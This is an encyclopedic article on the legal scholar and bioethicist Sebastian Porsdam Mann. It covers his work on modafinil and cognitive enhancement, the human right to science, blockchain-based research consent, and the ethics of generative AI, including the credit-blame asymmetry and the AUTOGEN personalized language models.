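# Sebastian Porsdam Mann: career and work in bioethics, human rights law and the ethics of generative AI

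## Training, academic posts and early work in neuroethics

Sebastian Porsdam Mann is a legal scholar and bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen who studies moral questions raised by medicine and the life sciences. He took his first doctorate in neuroethics, the branch of bioethics concerned with what people may do to the brain and what follows from knowing how it works. His early papers concern drugs that might sharpen attention and memory in healthy people. He then turned to the human right to share in science and its benefits and, from 2023, to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to write in response to requests. His work on LLMs is the best known. It includes AUTOGEN, a set of models that he and his co-authors trained further on the published writings of three of them, and the argument that people who use generative AI can deserve full blame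 for harmful output but less credit for good output.

### Education and posts

The fullest account of his career is the University of Copenhagen's staff announcement, *New postdoc at CeBIL* (2024), which begins with his military service. According to an author note in The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *The Right to Science*, he served in the security division of the German military police, but the university omits this detail and a bookseller's blurb is weak evidence for it.

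Porsdam Mann first enrolled in philosophy at Cambridge. According to a short DIBSS profile from his postdoctoral years, he soon became interested in the sciences of the mind and graduated in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. He then did a PhD in neuroethics, also at Cambridge.

In October 2017 Porsdam Mann published an article in *The American Journal of Bioethics* with Christine Mitchell, executive director of the Center for Bioethics at Harvard Medical School, and others (Porsdam Mann, Porsdam and colleagues, 2017). He held a postdoctoral position at the centre by February 2018, when *Is the use of modafinil, a pharmacological cognitive enhancer, cheating?* appeared with his Harvard address on it (Porsdam Mann, de Lora Deltoro and colleagues, 2018). He was also a postdoctoral fellow of the Carlsberg Foundation, a Danish funder of research, at Copenhagen and Oxford. According to the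 bookseller's note, he was based in the Division of Philosophy at Copenhagen and hosted at Oxford by the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. That centre, now the Uehiro Oxford Institute, does philosophical research on practical moral problems, many in medicine and biotechnology.

He then became a doctoral student again, this time in law. According to the biographical note in *The Right to Science* (2022), which he edited with the Copenhagen law professor Helle Porsdam, he was a DPhil researcher (Oxford's term for a PhD student) in international human rights law at Oxford's law faculty. Woodslane's author note for *Scientific Freedom* (2023) lists him as a research fellow in the same faculty and chief academic officer of A&BC Consulting, a firm he founded with one of his co-authors. He was still completing the Oxford degree when Copenhagen announced his arrival in February 2024. Sciencenews'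 *Sebastian Porsdam Mann*, a profile published after the move, lists "DPhil pending", and completion remains unconfirmed.

His move to the Center for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law (CeBIL), part of Copenhagen's law faculty, was announced on 13 February 2024. CeBIL studies how patents, regulation and other law affect new medicines and biotechnology. His plans on arrival included a monograph on the history and theory of the right to science and several works on how scholars might use LLMs adapted to individual people.

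He joined as a postdoc and was very probably an assistant professor by the middle of 2026, though the date of the promotion is unclear. The law faculty's staff list, the University of Copenhagen's *Find a researcher at the Faculty of Law*, gave his title as assistant professor in June 2026, as does the InterAcademy Partnership's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann*. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* listed him as a postdoc in March 2026, and the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *People* still did so in late November. The employer's list deserves the most weight, since profiles at partner institutions often go years without an update.

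His other current post is as a visiting associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS). The university's Centre for Biomedical Ethics is part of its medical school. The centre's staff teach and research bioethics and support clinical and research ethics work. The Pioneer Centre profile listed his affiliation by March 2026.

### Savulescu and Earp

Two people recur as co-authors in Porsdam Mann's later work. His connection with Julian Savulescu, a moral philosopher who trained in medicine, is the older of the two and predates the first LLM paper by years. *Sebastian Porsdam Mann*, a profile from his time as a doctoral student by the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which gave him a fellowship, lists three professors he was working under: Barbara Sahakian at Cambridge, a Professor Mohammed at Linnaeus University and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden,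 and Savulescu at Oxford. Savulescu was also his mentor for the fellowship.

The connection with Savulescu also helps to explain why Porsdam Mann later held affiliations in both Oxford and Singapore. According to the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics, which he now heads, Savulescu founded Oxford's Uehiro Centre in 2003 and moved to Singapore in 2022. Both men also worked on cognitive enhancement. In *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014) had asked how neuroscience could advance the ethical debate about enhancing drugs, including the question of cheating.

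The start of Porsdam Mann's work with Brian Earp is harder to date. Earp is an associate professor at the NUS centre and, according to PhilPeople's *Brian D. Earp*, also a research affiliate of the Uehiro Oxford Institute and director of the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society. He and Porsdam Mann had co-authored the AUTOGEN paper with Savulescu by 2023. They may have met earlier through Oxford, but this is a guess based on their overlapping affiliations. Their collaboration continued, and NUS Medicine's *CE Bulletin May 2025 Issue 42* (2025) lists an article by all three and others on software that would predict the wishes of patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

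### Is it cheating to take modafinil?

Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs or other technology to improve mental performance beyond the treatment of illness. Porsdam Mann's early work on it centres on modafinil, a prescription drug for narcolepsy that some healthy students and academics take to help them concentrate. Porsdam-Mann and Sahakian (2015) reviewed the safety of such drugs and two ethical concerns, fairness and coercion. The 2018 paper, which he wrote with Pablo de Lora Deltoro, Thomas Cochrane and Christine Mitchell, discusses the same concerns and examines the claim, which some universities had begun to make, that taking the drug is cheating.

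Surveys cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues found that anywhere from 2 to 35 per cent of students and faculty used cognitive-enhancing drugs without a prescription. The estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed and which drugs they are asked about. More recently, Newton (2024), in *Student cognitive enhancement with non-prescribed modafinil*, put the figure for modafinil at about 10 per cent of British university students.

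The four authors adopt a definition under which a practice is cheating if it violates an established moral or legal rule. A university can therefore turn modafinil use into cheating by writing a rule against it. The authors ask whether there would be a good reason for such a rule, and they go through the possible reasons.

The paper first considers authenticity. The President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, had argued in 2003 that excellence achieved through drugs is less worthy because it spares people the hard work and belongs partly to the drug. The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar point about sport, that the more the enhancement does, the more our admiration moves from the player to the pharmacist. The paper tests this argument on a college in L. Frank Baum's *The Emerald City of Oz*, where students learn algebra and Greek by swallowing pills. It accepts that those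 students deserve no praise for their algebra, but holds that they would deserve praise for any discoveries they made with what they knew. On this view, effort has no moral worth of its own. Professors who injured their own heads so that they had to work twice as hard for the same output would not deserve promotion for it, and a student with a brilliant, engaging teacher has not cheated because learning came easily.

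Unlike the pills of Oz, modafinil conveys no information, and a scholar who takes it must still read, discuss and think. The authors distinguish this from ghostwriting, arguing that people who sign somebody else's work have achieved nothing that merits recognition. The defence of modafinil therefore does not fully apply to a tool that drafts the text itself, and Porsdam Mann had to find other arguments about credit in his later work on LLMs.

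The paper discusses coercion by contrasting two hypothetical cases. In the first, research on sleep sets off a fad for competitive napping, and academics who dislike naps feel forced to nap to keep up. A ban would be absurd because, although the pressure is real, naps do no harm and anyone can stay awake and accept somewhat lower output. In the second, academics compete by working 20-hour days, and people who refuse lose promotions or their jobs. A ban makes sense here because heavy pressure is combined with serious harm. The paper argues that modafinil is much closer to the first case.

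Their evidence on pressure comes from surveys. In a survey of more than 6,000 Swiss students, 9.8 per cent of those who used enhancers mentioned competitive pressure as a motive and 2.8 per cent mentioned other people's use. In a German survey of more than 1,500 school and university students, 7.5 per cent said they would take enhancers if their friends did. These figures are low, but they come from places where most people did not take the drugs. They also cite a study in which students were more willing to take a hypothetical enhancer if half or all of their peers were taking it, and they accept that pressure may grow as use spreads.

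The short-term evidence on harm is reassuring. A review of ten years of modafinil overdoses in the records of California's poison control system found 54 minor cases, 11 moderate ones and none of high severity. One meta-analysis of sleep apnoea patients found three times as many mild or moderate adverse events with the drug as without it, but no difference in serious ones. However, there were also at least five serious skin reactions in children and adolescents and one reported death. The paper states that there were no data on long-term use and adds that much depends on how people use the drug. Someone who finishes work early and goes for a run may become healthier, while someone who uses it to sleep less runs the known risks of lost sleep.

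The paper's most original argument is about fairness. Porsdam Mann recalls noticing at high school that some classmates had professors as private tutors while others had never learned to manage their time. Modafinil is cheap by comparison. An informal search in November 2017 found generic pills at one to two dollars each from overseas pharmacies, against up to 50 dollars for a branded pill on prescription. Some studies had also found larger effects in people with lower IQ scores, so wide access might narrow the gap between students. The authors concede that the present law favours people willing to buy on the black market or lie to a doctor. They suggest reconsidering the law and mention a proposal to sell the drug over the counter, perhaps to people who pass a test on its risks.

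The authors then make two positive arguments. First, they argue that universities exist mainly to produce and spread knowledge, which benefits everyone, and that this matters more than who gets ahead of whom. Second, they challenge critics to name a morally relevant difference between modafinil and accepted aids. If modafinil is unnatural, so are spectacles and textbooks. Food also enters the body and affects the brain, and few people can afford private tutors. For each proposed difference, the authors find an accepted practice that shares it, and they conclude that any differences are of degree and not of kind. They allow that a critic could still object to modafinil because of inequality, but only if the critic also objected to private schools and exceptionally gifted teachers. They see no justification for treating only these drugs as cheating.

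The first of these arguments assumes that drugs such as modafinil raise academic results, but the authors acknowledge that they know of no study showing this. In the trials they cite, healthy, rested volunteers on modafinil did score higher on tests of planning, attention and memory. However, a 2015 review, *Cognitive enhancement with methylphenidate and modafinil*, found little evidence of any useful enhancement in well-rested users. If that is right, the gain in knowledge that was supposed to outweigh the other concerns may be very small. The charge of cheating would also weaken, since a drug with no effect gives nobody an unfair advantage.

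The second argument faces a more serious objection: even if the differences are only of degree, they can be large enough to matter. *Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers* makes a version of this point, noting that large doses of caffeine or nicotine do not bring the intense focus that people seek from the newer drugs, so the comparison with coffee understates what is new. Likewise, naps and 20-hour days both put pressure on colleagues, and the case for a ban depends on how much pressure and harm there is. Nobody had measured modafinil's long-term harm. The paper gives good reason to reject a rule that condemns the drug merely for being a drug, or for making work easier, but it does not show that a university would be wrong to discourage regular use until someone has studied the effects of taking it for years.

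## The human right to science and consent to data use, to 2023

Before he turned to LLMs, Porsdam Mann wrote extensively about the human right to science, a subject that overlapped with his Oxford doctorate in human rights law. In the same years he also worked on how patients could share their medical records with researchers and keep some control over them.

### Two short treaty articles

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but the Declaration was a statement of ideals, not a treaty. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), which binds the states that ratify it, recognises a right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also requires states to take steps to conserve, develop and spread science, respect the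 freedom that research needs, and encourage international cooperation. Both articles also include the right to take part in cultural life and the right of authors to protection of their interests in their own work. By 2021 the Covenant had 170 parties. The United States had signed but not ratified it.

For decades hardly anyone used the right to science. Treatment Action Group (2020), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, points out that the treaty text runs to fewer than 150 words and leaves much unsaid. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann add that the subject is vast, that the right comes near the end of both documents, and that lawyers classed it with cultural rights, which were themselves underdeveloped. When the two editors and their colleagues reviewed the literature, they found only 78 publications. The vagueness probably contributed to the neglect, because it is hard to accuse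 a government of breaching an undefined duty, and without accusations there was little pressure to define it.

Porsdam Mann's first major contribution was "Advocating for science progress as a human right", an appeal to scientists published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. The paper argued that the human right to science adds a legal and moral dimension to disputes about research funding, scientific freedom and access to data, and it encouraged researchers to learn about the right and tell others. His seven co-authors included the geneticist George Church and the human rights lawyer Yvonne Donders. He and Donders also worked together on a longer review, published in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2020, that called the right a "sleeping beauty".

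### What the UN committee clarified

*General comment No. 25* (2020) is an official interpretation of the right to science by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant. According to Global Campus of Human Rights, the committee adopted it on 6 March 2020, five days before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

The committee counts both research and its results as science, provided that the claims are open to testing. The benefits include products such as vaccines, knowledge itself, and the critical thinking that citizens need in a democracy. The English text of the Declaration uses the word "share" for people's right to scientific advancement, while the French, Spanish and Russian texts use words meaning "participate". The committee therefore concludes that people have a right to do science as well as to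 receive its products, and that states should help amateurs who want to take part.

The committee divides states' duties into the three types usual in human rights law. A state must respect the right, for example by not censoring research or spreading disinformation about it. It must protect people from interference by others, such as a company that uses its funding to restrict what scientists do. It must also fulfil the right by paying for education, research and access. Poorer states may take longer to meet many of these duties, but all states must end discrimination immediately and give priority to a list of core obligations. These include ensuring access to the applications of science that are critical to health and directing public research money first to the areas of greatest need.

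The document's legal weight is less clear. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann expected it to heavily influence international law. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, describe it more cautiously as a non-binding pronouncement. A government that rejects the committee's reading of "share" is still bound by Article 15, but no court has to accept the committee's interpretation of the article.

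### The 2021 volume

*The Right to Science: Then and Now*, which Porsdam Mann edited with Helle Porsdam, came out online in November 2021 with a print date of 2022. The first part traces the history of the right, the second covers its present meaning, including what it offers people with disabilities, and the third is about putting it into practice. Mikel Mancisidor, the main author of the general comment, wrote the opening chapter, and nearly all the contributors adapted their chapters to take account of the new comment.

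In their introduction, Porsdam and Porsdam Mann present the right as an answer to growing distrust of science. Research is becoming harder to follow, many people lack the internet access or the training to tell sound work from false, and politicians exploit the confusion. Democracies depend on decisions based on evidence, so the loss of trust harms everyone. The editors think the right can help because it entitles people to the findings of science and a say in its direction, and because it also covers the harm science can do. This is a plausible reason for governments to fund open access and science education, but the right is weaker as a remedy for distrust, since someone who thinks experts are lying will not necessarily be reassured by a legal entitlement to their work.

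Porsdam Mann also co-wrote two of the chapters. One, written with Stjepan Orešković, applies the right to science to the pandemic and distinguishes "slow" science, which follows the full scientific method, from "fast" science, which is done under time pressure. Patients needed treatments immediately, but governments that removed too many safeguards risked losing the public's trust.

The other chapter, *The Right to Science in Practice* (2021), which he wrote with Donders and Porsdam, is the more ambitious. It proposes a test in four steps for any policy that affects science:

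1. Does the policy concern a benefit of scientific progress or one of its applications? If so, everyone has a provisional right to it.
2. Does the policy advance that right or restrict it? A restriction may be a suspension of the right in an emergency, a step back from what people already enjoy, or an ordinary limitation. Suspensions and steps back need exceptional reasons.
3. If it is an ordinary limitation, is it lawful, compatible with the core obligations and proportionate? It must be the least restrictive way to reach its aim, and its burdens must not exceed its benefits.
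4. Which of the remaining options would do most for the general welfare, counting each person equally?

Suppose a government wants to lengthen the patent on a tuberculosis drug. The drug is an application of science, so the right covers it. A longer patent would restrict access by keeping cheap copies off the market, and if copies were already on sale, people would lose access they already had. The government may reply that patents fund invention, but it would then have to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. The general comment mentions one such method, a cash reward for a successful new drug that does not depend on later sales, so the longer patent would probably fail at the third step.

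The authors see this change of starting point as one of the most important features of the right. Intellectual property law denies access to people who cannot pay unless there is a good reason to make an exception, whereas the right to science gives everyone access unless there is a good reason to limit it.

The test is useful for showing a government what it has to justify, but its result depends heavily on facts that the test cannot supply. If fewer companies would develop tuberculosis drugs without long patents, wider access today would leave future patients with fewer new drugs, and the four steps include no rule for comparing the two groups. The authors say that they used only existing and largely uncontroversial legal concepts, but they admit that the duty to choose the option with the greatest welfare, and not merely an acceptable one, rests partly on their own authority. Cheaper drugs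 may also not be enough, since the chapter quotes a paediatrician's view that poverty and inadequate health services keep existing medicines from the poor.

Dena Kirpalani, reviewing the book in *Human Rights Review* (2022), praised it as an accessible introduction with a comprehensive history, and singled out the chapter on disability. She also found that it did not examine how courts and other authorities have treated science and scientific evidence, and that it had too few feminist perspectives or views from the Global South. The first gap matters more for the editors' aim of making the right enforceable.

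Academic interest has grown since then. Knoppers and Beauvais (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health*, declare that the right's time has come. But Murphy (2025), in *Law, ethics, and the human right to science*, suspects that very few ethics committees or professional bodies know about the right, though this is her impression and not a survey result.

### When scientific freedom and access conflict

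Article 15 protects both researchers and the people who hope to benefit from research, and their interests can diverge. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says scientists should be free to set the aims and methods of their work, but it also wants the public to have a say in some decisions about the direction of research. A state can often satisfy both, for example by funding research on neglected diseases without forbidding anyone to study something else.

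Harder cases include disputes in which a company wants to keep its results secret, its scientists want to publish them and patients want to use them. The committee gives researchers a right in principle to publish, and allows contracts to restrict that right only where this is reasonable and consistent with the public interest. For dangerous research, it distinguishes between acquiring knowledge and using it. Precaution applies broadly to uses, but a state that limits the content of research must meet a strict burden of justification. The committee applies this reasoning to drug control, where international rules have impeded research on substances such as cannabis that have credible medical uses. The distinction is least helpful when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with a method for making a virus more contagious.

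Porsdam Mann returned to the subject in *Scientific Freedom: The Heart of the Right to Science*. The University of Copenhagen's research database dates the book to 2024, and the bookseller Bookcurl gives 16 January 2024, though some sellers list it as 2023. He wrote it with Helle Porsdam, Maximilian Schmid and Peter Treit, except for the last two of its nine chapters, which are by other contributors. According to the publisher's summary, the book treats scientific freedom as a constitutive part of the right to benefit from science. On that view, a government that interferes with research also wrongs the public that stood to gain from it, and scientists cannot invoke their freedom without regard to who benefits. One of the guest chapters, by the law professor Cesare Romano, covers bringing cases before the UN committee and partly fills the gap that Kirpalani found.

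Little of this work deals with AI. The 2021 volume's cover text mentions superintelligence among the coming technologies that the right could help governments to handle, and the general comment has a few paragraphs on AI. The committee uses them to ask states to ensure that automated systems do not discriminate and that someone can explain and answer for their decisions. It also wants large technology companies to have a legal duty to check their effects on human rights. Porsdam Mann does not appear to have published a study that applies the right to AI in detail. The closest is the defence of AUTOGEN, which appeals to society's interest in the progress of research.

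### Prosent and the patient's record

The general comment calls for public access to state-funded research data and for research participants' free and informed consent. With medical records, these two demands conflict. Porsdam Mann had already addressed the problem in 2016, in a paper with Savulescu and Sahakian on health records and the duty of easy rescue, the duty to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues then proposed a technical approach in *Blockchain, consent and prosent for medical research* (2020), which argues from the bioethical principles of autonomy, beneficence and justice, not from human rights law.

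A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, which add a new entry only when enough of them agree. Entries are grouped in blocks, and each block carries a timestamp and a hash of the previous block. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash, so tampering is easy to detect. Programs called smart contracts can run on the blockchain and act automatically when set conditions are met. The medical data stay elsewhere, for instance at the hospital, and the blockchain stores only permissions and a log of who used which data.

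The authors coined the word "prosent" for the ability such a system would give anyone involved in research, including patients, to offer or request data in advance, under a pseudonym and on stated conditions. Ordinary consent, by contrast, is a response to someone else's request.

Under ordinary consent, a woman with a rare disease whose record is at her local hospital waits until a researcher finds her, then signs a form or refuses. Under the scheme, she creates a pseudonymous profile that names her disease and sets her terms, for example that only university researchers may use her data and that the results must go into a public registry. A researcher, or another patient gathering data on the disease, can find the profile and send a request. The system confirms the researcher's credentials without revealing a name. In the most private version, the researcher's program runs on the encrypted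 record at the hospital and sends back only combined results from many patients. If the study plan changes significantly, a smart contract triggers a new consent request, and if the results never reach the registry, it cancels her consent. She can see who has used her data and withdraw permission without going through the study's staff.

This lets her start the research herself, attach conditions to it and check afterwards what happened, rather than only sign a form. The authors also cite a review of US Food and Drug Administration records that found failures to protect participants or obtain informed consent in 53 per cent of cases. That review looked at trials in which inspectors had identified misconduct, so the figure does not show how common the problem is in research generally.

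The scheme cannot guarantee that the woman understood her consent form, that her record was accurate, or that the analysis in a registered file is honest. A hash proves only that the form has not changed, and a smart contract can confirm only that the file reached the registry. A trusted institution is still needed to vouch that a pseudonymous "doctor" is a doctor. Withdrawal stops future use but cannot undo a finished analysis. Her pseudonym also gives little protection if only a handful of people in the country have her disease. The paper acknowledges that hashed personal data still count as personal under European law, and it lists the right to be forgotten among the unsolved legal problems, since a blockchain is designed so that nobody can erase it.

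They also acknowledge that the technology does not determine how much control patients should have. Full control supports autonomy, but if many people refuse, those who remain may be unrepresentative and the results unreliable. The same system could share data by default and let people opt out, or even remove the option to refuse, which would be justified by the risk having become minimal. They leave this choice open and call it an ethical one. In 2020 the systems were at the proof-of-concept stage, and using them required some knowledge of cryptography.

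The bioethicist Vasiliki Rahimzadeh responded the same year. In *Pros and cons of prosent as an alternative to traditional consent* (2020), she called the case for blockchain compelling, but in an accompanying post, *Can research participants break from the chain of traditional data sharing consent?* (2020), she raised the question of children's consent. Parents give permission for their children, who may decide differently at 18, and it was unclear how the system would pass control to them. The transfer could presumably be automated, but it is harder to determine what the new adults can do about data that researchers have already used.

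Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, with Porsdam Mann as last author, introduced "demonstrated consent" in the 2025 paper *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*. The idea does not occur in the 2020 paper. Biobanks store tissue and other samples for future studies, so donors often agree to uses that nobody can yet describe. Under the proposal, each sample would get its own blockchain token, which would record planned and past uses and be updated with every new one. An LLM with access to the record would explain it to donors. Prosent let people set terms and make requests, while demonstrated consent is meant to keep them informed after they have agreed. It deals more directly with the problem of understanding, but an accurate record is of little use to donors if the LLM explains it wrongly.

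## The turn to language models: AUTOGEN, credit and blame, 2023 to 2024

Porsdam Mann began publishing on LLMs in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. An essay he wrote with Savulescu for the NUS medical school (Porsdam Mann and Savulescu 2023) is the closest thing to a first-person account of the move. It begins with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. Many worries about LLMs, such as skewed training data and invented facts, resembled ones bioethicists knew from earlier technologies. Other issues seemed to the two men to have no parallel, and they "set out to investigate these in a series of papers" with colleagues.

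The papers also connect to his earlier work on enhancement. "AUTOGEN" calls its tool a form of "academic enhancement" and suggests that the enhancement debate holds lessons for its use, and the essay cites the modafinil paper. Porsdam Mann probably came to LLMs partly through the older question of how much of an achievement still belongs to someone whose tools made it easier, though he has not said so.

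### Full blame, partial credit

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a short Comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2023, sets out the argument about credit and blame. It has 14 authors, with Porsdam Mann and Earp as joint first authors and Savulescu as senior author.

Philosophers had long discussed "responsibility gaps", cases in which an AI system does harm and it is unclear who, if anyone, is to blame. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors ask who can take credit when the output is good. They start from two common views about responsibility. People can deserve blame for unintended harm if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for a good result only if they made some effort, showed some talent or sacrificed something. An LLM can remove most of the effort and talent that a piece of writing used to need, but using one does not excuse carelessness,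 so the user has less claim to credit and is still just as exposed to blame.

Suppose a blogger asks an LLM for a post about a new vaccine, skims the result and publishes it. If the post is accurate and helps thousands of readers, the blogger has done some good, but writing a one-line request took no skill and almost no effort. If the post contains a dangerous error, the blogger is to blame for publishing medical advice without checking it, even though the LLM wrote the error and the blogger put in little work.

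The argument applies best to careless users. Someone who spends a week testing an LLM's draft against the medical literature has made an effort and may deserve a good deal of credit. If an error remains after that week, the user was not negligent, and the argument gives no reason for full blame. The Comment stays within this limit by referring to deliberate or careless errors. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu went further in their essay, hypothesising that users are "fully responsible" for harms from their use of LLMs, even unintended ones. That claim would need another argument, for instance that anyone who publishes a text guarantees it.

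The asymmetry also applies outside AI. A person who publishes a ghostwriter's work unread is in the same position, and the essay acknowledges that the point covers instructions to other people, but LLMs make the situation common. The argument is consistent with the modafinil paper's claim that effort has no moral worth of its own, because effort is only one of three routes to credit, and a student who learns easily can still show talent.

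The authors expect the asymmetry to produce "achievement gaps", a term that two of them, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had introduced earlier. Workers who used to write reports may end up supervising the LLMs that write them. The reports would still be useful, but fewer would be achievements a person could claim credit for, and the supervisor would still be held responsible for the mistakes.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the argument influential. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) uses it to argue that, without a clear standard of authorship, users miss out on credit but still take the blame, and that an author must be a human who can defend, correct or retract the work.

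### Proposals for journals, universities and developers

Most of the Comment's recommendations concern publishing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends four criteria for authorship. The authors thought an LLM could arguably meet two of them, contributing to the research and drafting the manuscript. It could approve the final version only in an empty sense, and it could not answer for the work's accuracy and integrity. They wanted journals to state whether an LLM may be an author. They themselves thought an LLM that meets only some of the criteria belongs in the acknowledgements.

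They also wanted publishers to require researchers to state whether, how and why they had used an LLM, and to include the prompts and the resulting text in an appendix. Shortening a few sentences or generating a title would need no disclosure. They followed the rule themselves, reporting that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document from which they took some themes. By January 2025 Porsdam Mann had come to oppose a duty to document every prompt. He told Sjøgren, in *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical* (2025), that it would drive researchers to hide their use of LLMs.

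For universities, the authors suggested more oral and in-person exams, or courses that assess how students learn as well as what they hand in. They considered better detection software but warned that existing tools made too many errors to rely on and that detection could become a futile arms race. On copyright, they argued that a user's claim should depend on the labour or creativity they contributed, and that a text with too little human input has no author. They recommended that developers warn users about inaccurate output, improve content moderation and learn from self-regulation in biomedicine. They also said that nobody should use LLM output in important decisions until the technology improved.

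The demand for disclosure follows most directly from the argument, because readers need to know how someone wrote a text to judge how much credit the writer deserves. The advice on moderation and public consultation is sensible, but it does not depend on the asymmetry between credit and blame.

### AUTOGEN

In July 2023 Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nikolaj Møller, Suren Vynn and Savulescu published their paper on AUTOGEN in *The American Journal of Bioethics*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. An LLM predicts the next word or part of a word, and fine-tuning adjusts these predictions to fit the new texts better. The model keeps much of its general knowledge of language but writes more like its new examples.

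The team made three models, one each from the published papers of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, and a fourth from the papers of all three. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu explain that they used only papers on which the person was first author, because the first author had done most of the writing. The team had the models draft introductions and other sections from the titles and abstracts of real and hypothetical papers. Judging informally, they found many of the drafts better than ordinary GPT-3's in format, style, overall quality and new ideas, though the quality also varied more. They were more confident about the models' prose than about the ideas in the drafts.

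This showed that the technique could work, but not how independent readers would rank the drafts, how often the drafts contained errors, or whether a scholar would finish a good paper sooner. It was also unclear how much of the gain came from personalization. GPT-3 had no special training in academic prose, so training it on papers by any competent bioethicist might have improved its introductions. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed blinded judges to compare text from each author's model with text from models trained on similar papers by strangers.

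Other researchers ran stricter tests. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, the model produced four answers to each, and 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People without a background in philosophy did little better than chance.

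Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much larger study, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. Graduates of leading US writing programmes and several LLMs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Expert readers, who had the same training as the human writers, strongly preferred the human passages when the LLMs had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, these readers had an estimated 74 per cent chance of choosing the AI passage for its likeness to the author's style and 58 per cent for its quality. A leading AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the earlier AI passages but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

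The study makes the central claim about style much more credible than AUTOGEN's evidence did. It does not test whether a fine-tuned model can argue well, because fiction can succeed without being true.

Porsdam Mann and his colleagues rebuilt the AUTOGEN models on GPT-3.5 soon after the first paper. The gains were modest. Drafts stayed coherent for longer, and the models handled unfamiliar requests better. Both the original and rebuilt models are now several generations old. Complaints that AUTOGEN lacked original ideas were fair in 2023, but they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

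### The critics and the reply

The journal published the paper with a set of short commentaries, and *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024) replies to them. The reply relies heavily on co-creation, in which a person shapes, checks and edits what the LLM produces and takes responsibility for the result, rather than pasting in the output unread.

Ostertag, in *Meaning by Courtesy*, denied that LLM text has meaning in the ordinary sense. Readers assume that someone meant the words and wrote them in good faith, so they tend to trust the text and expect it to be coherent. But an LLM has no intention to communicate. Readers supply any coherence themselves, and their misplaced trust leads them to miss falsehoods and contradictions.

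The authors replied that meaning does not always depend on what a writer intended. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by the ordinary sense of its words and by how states have since applied it. LLMs also learn from text by people who meant what they wrote. The authors' main argument was that an editor who checks and affirms a draft gives it their own communicative intention, even if they change nothing. This answers the claim about meaning well, since people regularly sign letters that others drafted and fully mean what is in them. It answers the worry about trust less well, because readers cannot tell whether anyone checked the text, or how carefully.

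David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini worried that AUTOGEN could harm the integrity of the literature by making it easier to write up poor ideas or repackage old ones. It might also reproduce biases from a scholar's earlier papers that would be hard to notice. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors replied that scholars who write without an LLM repeat their biases too, and that an LLM can help find them. They thought the harm would depend on whether authors and journals kept to normal standards of quality.

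That answer relies heavily on peer review, which Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, expected LLMs to strain. Erler also favoured upholding standards over a ban, which he thought nobody could enforce, but he warned that a surge in submissions would leave reviewers with less time for each. Scholars under pressure to publish might also turn to the same few LLMs for ideas, making their thinking as well as their prose more alike. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors accepted much of this and said that only a radical change in how institutions fund and evaluate research would solve the problem. They added that scholars could use the time saved to work a four-day week. Few people competing for a permanent post would feel free to do so while their rivals published more.

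The AUTOGEN paper had raised a concern about inequality, since scholars with many publications have more text to train a model on. Hazem Zohny replied that junior researchers could train models on senior colleagues' work. Chakrabarty and colleagues later found no link between the amount of an author's text and how well the fine-tuned model performed. But they used authors' complete works, so the finding may not hold for a student with two articles.

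Sebastian Laacke and Charlotte Gauckler objected that more papers do not amount to moral progress. They argued that ethics requires critical reflection, discussion and attention to the people whom a decision affects, and they doubted that LLMs could even summarise arguments properly. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors had Anthropic's Claude 2 write the summary of this commentary in their reply, and they judged it fair. They also cited studies in which LLMs wrote consensus statements that combined different views, and text that readers rated at least as empathetic as human writing. The demonstration answers the doubt about summaries but not the larger objection, because a text can sound empathetic without its author having consulted any of the patients it discusses. Under co-creation, the human author would still have to consult them, and faster drafting would not shorten that work.

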